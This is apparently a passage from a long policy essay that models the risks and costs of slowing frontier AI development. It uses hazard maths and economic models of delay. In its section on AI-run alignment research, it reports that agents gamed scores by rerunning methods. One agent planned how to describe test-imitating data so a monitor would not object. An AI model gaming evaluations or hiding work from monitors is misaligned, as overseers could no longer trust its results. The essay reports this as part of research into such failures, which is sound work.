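McAleese used the distinction between state risk and step risk to compare AI with other threats, such as engineered pathogens, but it also applies within AI. A model in use poses a state risk, because every month gives it more chances to do harm. Training a more capable model is a step risk, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave.

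To add the two together, it helps to express both as a *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophes would happen if conditions stayed the same. A hazard of 0.01 a month means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe in that month. If the hazard over a whole period adds up to H, the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

1 − e^(−H)

Suppose developers take 18 months to reach some level of capability. The models in use during that time carry a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.18, and the advances themselves add another 0.20. The total hazard, H, is then 0.38, and the probability of catastrophe is 32%. If developers take 36 months instead and learn nothing about safety, the models in use add 0.36, but the advances still add 0.20 because they are the same advances. H rises to 0.56 and the probability to 43%. If safety research halved both kinds of hazard over the 36 months,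 H would be 0.28 and the probability 24%. With these invented numbers, the same slowdown could raise the risk by 11 percentage points or lower it by 8, depending on what people learned about safety.

### Putting safety research into the sum

The economist Li Gan (2026) turns this reasoning into a full model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly danger will never exceed a fixed ceiling. To keep a rival from catching up, the regulator also wants to promise that development will never fall more than a year behind schedule. It must make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

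The model follows one AI company, or lab, which divides its computing power (compute) between serving customers, improving capability and studying safety.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability | 0 for AI that fully automates software engineering, 1 for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| K | The lab's compute | Doubles every 6 months |
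| i, x, s | Shares of compute for customers, capability research and safety research | 45%, 50% and 5% at full speed |
| φ(F) | How productive capability research is with the help of a model of capability F | Rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 |
| S | Safety knowledge | Starts at 0, and every 0.69 added halves the hazard |
| σ | Safety knowledge gained in a month at the usual 5% share | 0.086, enough to remove 8.3% of all later hazard |
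| y(s) | How many times faster knowledge grows when safety gets share s | 1 at 5%, 2.74 at 100% |
| h(F) | State hazard a month, before any safety knowledge | 0.002 at the start, 2.82 at the end |
| k(F) | Step hazard for each unit of capability gained, before any safety knowledge | Chosen to make step and state hazard equal at full speed |

Three equations connect these quantities. Writing dF/dt for the speed at which capability grows and dS/dt for the speed at which safety knowledge grows,

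dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^0.5

dS/dt = σ·y(s)

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

A lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, because of the square root in the top equation. Safety research has even steeper diminishing returns. A lab that moves all its compute to safety has twenty times as much compute for safety research but learns only 2.74 times as fast.

In the hazard equation, the state risk h(F) accumulates every month that a model of capability F is in use. The step risk k(F)·dF/dt is higher when the lab moves faster, but a lab that moves half as fast takes twice as long, so the total step risk of reaching a given capability is the same at any speed. The factor e^(−S) reduces both risks by the same proportion. Slowing down without safety research therefore adds state risk and leaves total step risk unchanged, as in the invented example.

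At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from F = 0 to F = 1, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75%. Progress is slow at first and then very fast, because compute grows and AI does more of the research. The lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which account for three quarters of the risk.

### What the two promises require

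The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would happen after about eleven days on average. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

Even with all its compute on safety, the lab gains only 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 of safety knowledge a month. At this rate, one halving takes 2.9 months and the full 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

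If safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes, the 17.2 months get longer in proportion. They reach 30 months when productivity is 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed value, and below that the regulator can't keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, the lab would need about 34 months, however the pauses and slowdowns were arranged. Productivity actually has to be higher than 0.57 of the assumed value, because a lab that spends all its compute on safety for 30 months has none left for building the final model.

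Gan also describes a plan that does keep both promises. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month schedule with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50% and give the other 87.5% to safety.

This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that level, the lab gains 1.96 of safety knowledge in the first year and 2.78 over the next 18 months, for a total of 4.74, or about 6.8 halvings. This is one halving more than the minimum, because the step hazard doubles the danger as the lab reaches the final model. The probability of catastrophe is then 8%.

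Under this plan, customers would receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan leaves a 2% risk. Under the same assumption, a version with seven and a half months of safety research at the start leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value. For values between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan would work.

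The ceiling alone would be weak protection. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk under the plan is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### Where the 75% comes from

The drop in the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40% with a 12-month pause at the start is an input to the model, not a result. Gan took both percentages from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which offers them "for the sake of example" and describes the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain. The 40% there is for a different policy, in which outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan represented that policy as a 12-month pause and chose the value of σ that makes the pause produce 40%.

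The arithmetic still shows how a pause works in the model. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Over a twelve-month pause at the usual 5% share, the lab gains 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 of safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, and so reduces it to 0.493. The year of waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous. The new total is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%.

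Many people think 75% is far too high. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates are between 5% and 10%. Gan therefore ran the scenario again with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The productivity limits of 0.57 and 0.69 did not change, but Gan also lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk each time. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the same formula gives much lower minimums, shown in the last column.

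| Risk at full speed | Ceiling lowered in proportion (a month) | Minimum productivity with that ceiling | Minimum productivity if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

People who think AI is less dangerous, but would accept the same maximum risk, can therefore rely on much less productive safety research. Those who want to reduce the risk 57-fold need the same research productivity whatever their initial estimate of the risk.

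The length of the full-speed path matters less. If it takes 36 months rather than 18, the limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59. But in that case the plan that begins with a year of safety research loses 43% of five-year services, because customers wait four years before receiving any services.

### How far apart the guesses are

In 2022, McAleese guessed that an advanced AI built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Going from 50% to 49% reduces the total hazard by about 3%, whereas a year of research at the usual share reduces it by 64% in Gan's scenario. On the model's scale, McAleese's guess is a productivity of about 0.03, far below the 0.57 that the two promises require. At McAleese's rate, halving the hazard 5.8 times would take about 50 years, even if all compute went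 to safety.

The two figures apply to different periods. McAleese, who called the estimate very uncertain, had in mind a small field of human researchers working on the models of 2022. The AI Futures Project imagined a period when AI does much of the research. But neither figure is based on measurements, and together they range from a delay that achieves almost nothing to one that removes most of the danger.

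If the true value is near the bottom of this range, a strict limit on monthly risk could increase the total risk. Gan simulated a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the limit. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, with the full-speed risk held at 75%, the lab falls more than four years behind schedule, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points. The risk in each month is lower, but the lab spends so many more months near the limit that the total is higher.

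### Does safety come with time or with capability?

Pachocki's two examples, learning from human feedback and reading a model's written reasoning, suggest that safety research becomes more productive as AI models improve. In the mathematical model, σ would rise with F. But reading the reasoning is also becoming less reliable, so some safety knowledge loses its value over time.

Both effects favour a later pause, and Gan tested how much they matter. In the test, the lab pauses for 12 months and moves its capability-research compute to safety, then continues along the original path.

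| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still protects at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

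Even if safety research becomes three times as productive, starting the pause at once is best as long as the knowledge lasts, because early knowledge reduces risk throughout development. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, and then the gain is about three points. The AI Futures Project believes time late in the process is much more valuable, since smarter AI systems could help with alignment and government. That may be right if productivity rises far more than threefold. But if safety research stays equally productive and its results last, starting a pause after about month 17 is no longer worthwhile, because the model in use is already so dangerous by then.

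How much knowledge fades matters more than the timing. If half fades by the end, the plan that begins with a year of safety research needs a research productivity of 1.07 to succeed, which is higher than the scenario assumes. This makes Amodei's complaint about studying the models of 2023 more precise.

Researchers have a backlog of work on existing models, including the faults behind the attack on Hugging Face. This backlog is also evidence that extra time would help even without new models, though it is stronger evidence for the first year or two of a pause than for the tenth.

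Pachocki's examples are also weaker evidence against a pause than they seem. Until now, alignment researchers have nearly always had a better model to study within months, so naturally their main advances involved better models. Nobody has seen what they would achieve if frontier models stopped improving for two years and they had the best existing models and most of the computing power to themselves.

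### What AI-run alignment research has shown

If AI systems can do alignment research, researchers could achieve far more in the same time. A pause would also be less likely to stall the field, because the AI systems would keep working during it. By late 2026, there was some direct evidence of how well AI systems do this research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem when supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it can. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

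Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that the agents had not seen, and 0.47 on coding tasks. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's ordinary training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of a simple trial, but adds that such agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

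In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested how well AI agents could fix ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery and giving in to manipulative requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on small models. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method for each fault closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

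The methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced safety researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers cost $150.

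In another experiment on whether AI can align its own successors, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples, which suggests that fixing *known* faults may soon take few resources.

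How much safety this adds is harder to estimate. If danger fell in proportion to these scores, closing 96% of a gap would amount to 4.6 halvings of the danger, and closing 26% to less than half of one. The model requires 5.8. But the tests cover only faults that people already know how to measure. If such faults make up 80% of the danger and agents remove them completely, the danger falls fivefold, or 2.3 halvings. Achieving the required 5.8 halvings this way, a 57-fold reduction, would be possible only if the faults that nobody can measure made up less than 2% of the danger.

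Chen and colleagues recognise much of this. They point out that a new or rare fault may have no test, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve. Other faults may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so each experiment would take far longer than the half-hour training runs in the study. They worry that alignment would keep improving, but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The work also appeared under the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In both versions, they say they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

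A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. One agent wrote training data that imitated a test and planned how to describe it so that the monitor would not object. None of the reported results came from these attempts, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

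Honest agents could still mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of judgements that people are systematically bad at checking, such as what a test result implies about a more capable model. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. People might discover these mistakes only after releasing a dangerous system, whereas in most sciences later experiments reveal them.

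The evidence is also hard to combine, because different pieces may share the same weakness. Suppose a developer runs five tests, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-run research to make this problem worse, since the agents have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

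In Gan's model, errors of this kind would make S look larger than it is. If a regulator believes S is 4.74 when it is 3.74, the true hazard is about 2.7 times (a factor of e) what the regulator thinks. The hazard then exceeds the promised ceiling without anyone knowing.

AI agents have made one part of alignment research faster. According to Anthropic, the main bottleneck is shifting from having ideas and carrying them out to designing good tests for them. Better tests may need human judgement and long experiments, which extra months would help most. This supports slowing down if people use the time to work out what to measure, and not just to improve scores on existing tests.

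### What happens when a pause ends

A pause in frontier training creates an overhang if chips keep improving and data centres keep growing. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might also stockpile training data during a pause, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

In Gan's scenario, a lab that pauses for a year at the start and then resumes with its usual share of compute finishes only 5.2 months late, because it then makes 18 months of progress in about 11. In the model, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab catches up quickly and so spends less time with the more dangerous models. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, and the faster advance afterwards subtracts 0.201. But a pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the lab waits with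 a model that is already dangerous.

Critics who worry about overhang reject this result's assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. A fast advance may well be more dangerous than a slow one of the same size if it leaves developers less time to test each model and react to surprises. For example, if the monthly step hazard grew with the square of the speed, doubling the speed would double the danger of each step. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk in that case.

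Historical evidence for such jumps is thin. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external paused progress, which then jumped back to its earlier trend. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Cars then broke it repeatedly within two years using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime, but the record did not quite return to its old trend.

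This may be because governments rarely lift restrictions completely, and investors and skilled people leave a field where work has stopped. A pause also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, which slows progress on them too. AI Impacts concluded that overhang is possible but should not be the default expectation.

That is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because very few of these technologies went through an imposed pause that later ended. The last two reasons may also apply less to AI now than they did in 2023. If a pause stopped only the training of better models, companies could still sell their existing models to a very large number of customers. This would give them money to keep their staff and a reason to keep buying chips, so computing power might keep growing almost as fast as before.

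Overhang is therefore a reason to control how a pause ends. The plan that begins with a year of safety research does this by holding the lab to its original pace afterwards, even though the lab then has four times the computing power. A regulator would have to enforce that limit just when the lab could go much faster.

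## What delay costs and whom the status quo serves

People who object that a slowdown would preserve the status quo may mean that it would prolong suffering that advanced AI might relieve by curing diseases and reducing poverty. Or they may mean that the companies, countries and governments that now hold power would keep it. A slowdown could entrench the powerful while causing few additional deaths, or cause many deaths without entrenching the powerful.

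### A year of deaths

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent a share q of those deaths, a year's delay costs 60q million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by Δ, it saves an average of 8,000Δ million lives. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if

Δ > 60q/8,000 = 0.0075q

or 0.75q percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, for example, the year has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 points.

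McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point seemed pessimistic beside Gan's scenario, but it would pass this test even if AI prevented every death. The test is harder to pass if the initial risk is small. At a risk of 5%, a year of research would have to remove 7.5% of the risk to lower it by 0.375 percentage points, and at a risk of 0.3%, no delay could lower it that much.

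Slow adoption doesn't reduce the number of lives lost to a delay if the delay postpones the whole process, even if hospitals take years to use what AI discovers. Suppose AI prevents 10% of deaths in its first year, 20% in the second, and so on up to 50%. Starting a year later would mean extra deaths equal to 10% of a year's total in each of five years. These add up to 50% of a year's deaths, the same as if AI had prevented 50% from the start. Fewer lives would be lost if some of the benefits do not depend on frontier models. If the specialised systems that Ralston favours could deliver half of the medical gains on time, a year's delay would lead to half as many extra deaths.

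Deaths are also only part of present suffering. If AI made everyone's life twice as good, each person would lose the equivalent of a year at today's quality for every year of delay. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose 80 such years to extinction. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by 1/80, or 1.25 percentage points, to make up for the lost quality of life, before counting any deaths during the delay. People who expect AI to improve daily life that much have a stronger case against delay than the death toll alone provides.

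### Whose years count

Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, so the table assumes that someone AI saves from disease would live another 10 years. It assumes that the average person would lose 40 years of life to extinction.

| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Loss if everyone dies | Fall in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 60q million | 8 billion | 0.75q points |
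| Years of life, if AI cures diseases but people still age | 600q million | 320 billion | 0.19q points |
| Years of life, if AI also ends ageing and people live 1,400 years | 84q billion | 11.2 trillion | 0.75q points |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | One year in a billion | A billion years | 0.0000001 points |

Counting years of life makes delay easier to justify, unless AI can end ageing, because then an old person has as much to gain as a young one. People who care only about their own survival should compare how much a year's delay would lower the risk from AI with their own chance of dying that year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying, so almost any safety gain justifies waiting. Someone with a 10% chance of dying would need the delay to lower the risk by 10 percentage points, far more than most slowdowns could be expected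 to achieve.

### One philosopher, two starting points

The last row of the table follows Bostrom's (2003) reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*. If each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Reducing extinction risk still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A year's delay loses only about a billionth of what is at stake, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it. In the argument that Barnett disputes, Bostrom would therefore accept a delay of ten million years, a hundredth of a billion, to reduce the risk by one point.

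Anyone who counts future people should use a threshold higher than 0.0000001 points, because other disasters could end the human future during the delay. McAleese puts the risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which adds 0.0001 points to the threshold for each year of waiting. Man-made dangers are far larger, and Carlsmith put the risk from all catastrophes unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year.

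Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches very different advice by considering mainly the people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

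(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching at once with never launching. To find the best time to launch, he assumes that people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and that safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, p, at a proportional rate r. It is worth waiting longer as long as

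rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how fast waiting lowers the risk, and the right side is the average number of deaths a launch would prevent, so this is essentially the break-even rule above.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. But only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most are young enough to live for decades. At his rate, more than three times as many people die in the first years of a delay as really would. The table compares the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those from the same formula at the actual death rate.

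| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | How much that chance falls each year | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | By a tenth | None | None |
| 5% | By half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | By a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | By half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | By a tenth | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | By half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

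The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, since the people now alive would be older by then and dying at a higher rate. At a death rate of 1%, the 11-year wait would fall to just under nine years. Even so, someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably want a delay of several years if the risk is around 20%.

Bostrom's other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. In the case where he finds a best delay of eight months, discounting each later year by 3% lengthens it to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. He thinks people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the delay further.

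His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest in the months after the first sufficiently advanced system exists, when researchers can study it directly. So he would build that system quickly, then pause before general use, often for months or a few years. This plan depends on developers being able to study the system safely. In his models, the danger from the AI itself comes at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a testing environment. If a system can do serious harm while researchers are still studying it, building it quickly and then pausing is riskier than he allows.

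Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that anyone concerned mainly with existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late. His more recent paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is therefore not simply a change of mind. In an online discussion of that paper, he wrote of this focus on existing people that "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", though it may be one part of a more plausible view. Critics there replied that existing people also want their children to flourish and the world not to end, which a count of years leaves out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

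The critics are right that few people would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone alive got a good life first. But few would wait millions of years for one percentage point of safety either, so most people probably hold a view in between. If someone thinks, for example, that losing the whole human future would be as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, extinction counts double and the break-even point falls from 0.75q to about 0.38q.

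### Riches against survival

AI could also make people much richer, and the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that would justify. The 2023 working paper version of his *The AI Dilemma* (2024) sets out two models. In the simpler one, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of human extinction. In that model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth then no longer makes up for the risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption.

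How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefits of money level off faster, so that well-being has a ceiling, they should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use AI at all in either case, because the ratio of growth to risk is only five, which is less than the value of a year of life, already six.

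Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at the start, and the table shows the largest risk worth taking. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At 1.01, well-being grows with nearly every doubling of consumption, while at 2 and 3 it levels off.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
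|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they offset that risk directly. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, which is too high to accept for growth alone at γ = 2 but well within what better medicine would justify. The lives that AI might save are therefore a stronger argument against delay than faster growth, unless people's appetite for wealth is almost unlimited.

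As Jones acknowledges, the models leave out investment in safety, and it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be lowered any further. The models show when AI is worth its risk, but not whether delaying it would be better. A technology can pass the 29% test and still be worth postponing for a year if the delay halves the danger. Houlden (2024) added the option of pausing in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, and a correction in August 2025 showed that a pause is best in some cases.

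### Could faster growth be safer?

Existing technologies already carry some risk of catastrophe, which Jones leaves out by treating a world without AI as safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from this risk. If the world stopped developing at a point where the risk was 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving for ten thousand. It could survive in the long run only by reaching a level of technology at which the risk falls towards zero. The total risk along the way is the annual risk at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up across the levels, so passing through the dangerous levels twice as fast halves it.

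The danger might fall as societies get richer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more to them, so they give up more consumption for safety. The risk would then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, civilisation has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

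That gain is small enough that the benefits of slowing AI could well outweigh it. Holding *all* technology at today's level for ten years, with the same 0.1% annual risk, would lower humanity's chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. A slowdown that reduced the risk from AI by more than this would make humanity safer overall.

The argument also applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on their original schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero as a result. People who want to slow AI fear much the same thing.

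The argument so far concerns state risk. Faster growth leaves the total step risk unchanged if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. But it adds risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the speed, according to a passage from a later version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). The best speed is then limited, though still above zero. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a serious argument against permanent stagnation, but it leaves open whether AI is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

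The hope that wealth will make people more careful has another weakness. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites a comment on an early draft that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are.

### Would limits protect incumbents?

Limits on the rate of AI progress tend to entrench the leading companies, while limits on the level of capability erode their lead. Suppose a leader's best model has a capability of 2, a follower's has 1.5, and both gain 1 unit a year, so the follower is six months behind. If a regulator halves everyone's speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower is now a year behind. If the regulator instead forbids anyone to go above 2, the follower catches up in six months.

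Fixed compliance costs also burden small developers more than large ones. If safety tests cost $50 million, they take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget and half of a $100 million one. Regulators can avoid much of this problem by exempting companies whose models are well below the frontier, or by paying for the tests with a levy on the largest developers.

The leading companies have an interest in the outcome. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also mentions that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain. Pacing could still be necessary even if the critics are right, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. But the accusation is a good reason not to let the companies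 choose the limit. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products is close to what competition law normally forbids, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Protecting incumbents might have some safety benefits. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a theoretical model of competing developers and find that consolidation makes society better off in some circumstances. In their model, giving each company more resources always speeds up advanced AI, but can make it either safer or more dangerous. So breaking up the leaders and slowing them down are separate policies that may conflict.

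### Rich countries and poor people

Poor people have more to gain from AI and would accept more risk to get it. In Jones's model, with a 2% annual risk, 10% growth and γ = 2, using AI is worthwhile only if a year of life is worth no more than five years of consumption. It is worth six to the average American, who should therefore refuse, but only 2.5 to someone who consumes half as much, who should accept. A slowdown chosen by comfortable people in rich countries could therefore impose their caution on people who have less to lose.

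This assumes that poor people would receive the benefits, which nobody has promised them. Suppose only 10% of people would get Bostrom's 1,400-year lives and everyone else would go on as before. Average life expectancy would still rise at any risk of extinction below 77%. If only 1% benefited, it would rise at any risk below 25%, but the gamble would be bad for the other 99%, who would gain nothing and run the same risk of being killed. One critic in the discussion of Bostrom's paper feared a worse outcome, in which powerful people would align AI to themselves and use it to dominate everyone else for ever.

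People who want AI quickly for the sake of the poor should care as much about how its benefits reach poor people as about speed. Delay would help the benefits reach them only if governments and voters used the time to settle who controls the technology. Otherwise poor people would wait longer for the same share.

### Governments and the spread of power

Existing governments might gain more from a slowdown than companies would. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption could move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less openness and democratic oversight, and make a coup easier. A treaty without exemptions would avoid some of these risks, but enforcing it might require the kind of control that makes an indefinite pause worrying. Like Carlsmith, he is less concerned about a leading developer that slows down while it is ahead, and he adds that such a pause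 ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

Fast progress could also concentrate power. If capability doubles every six months, a company that is six months ahead is always twice as capable as its follower. When the follower's capability is 1 unit, the gap is also 1 unit, and eighteen months later the gap is 8 units. The lead is still six months, but the leader can do more with it. If AI is doing the research, the lead in time may grow too. A steady limit would keep the capability gap from widening, but would also make it last longer.

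On the other hand, fast progress can spread power when followers can copy the leaders cheaply and many people can use the results. A small firm with a good AI model can do work that once needed a large staff. But this depends on access to the best models, and their owners can withdraw that access or keep the models for themselves. Faster progress by the same few companies therefore does not guarantee that power will spread. People who worry about entrenchment would do better to press for open access to safety research, room for followers to catch up, and an expiry date on any emergency powers.

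### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about enhancing human intelligence, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias. People who think a change in one direction would be bad should consider a change in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present position happens to be the best one.

Accelerationists pass this test easily because they would gladly speed AI up. Bostrom passes too, since he finds that in many of his scenarios the best launch date is earlier than the default one. Narayanan could reply that laboratory progress matters much less than people suppose, so moderately speeding it up or slowing it down would make little difference.

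The test is harder for people who think the present pace is about right. Competition and investors' money largely determine that pace. A company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, which encourages it to go too fast. It would also collect only part of the benefit from a cure, which may make it go too slowly. These effects would cancel out only by a remarkable coincidence. The present pace is also quite new, since progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed in 2024. Anyone who thinks both the old pace and the new one were right has to explain why the right pace changed when the actual pace did.

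Someone can consistently oppose both a slowdown and a speed-up because they object to what governments would have to do to bring either about. But governments already affect the pace without meaning to, through measures Bostrom mentions such as chip export controls, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make it harder to replace workers with AI. A hypothetical chip shortage that halves the speed of AI progress also helps separate objections to a slower pace from objections to the means of slowing down. People who would want governments to restore the old speed with subsidies object to the slower pace itself. Those who would leave things alone object mainly to the laws and powers that a deliberate slowdown requires, and a better design might win them over.

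Advocates of slowing down should also take the test, by asking whether they would still want AI to slow down if it were already advancing at half its present speed. Amodei and Pachocki can answer that it depends on whether alignment and monitoring are keeping up, a reason that does not refer to the present pace. Someone who would want AI to slow down whatever its speed is arguing for a halt, and has to justify the much longer delay that a halt would bring.

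## Rivalry between companies and countries

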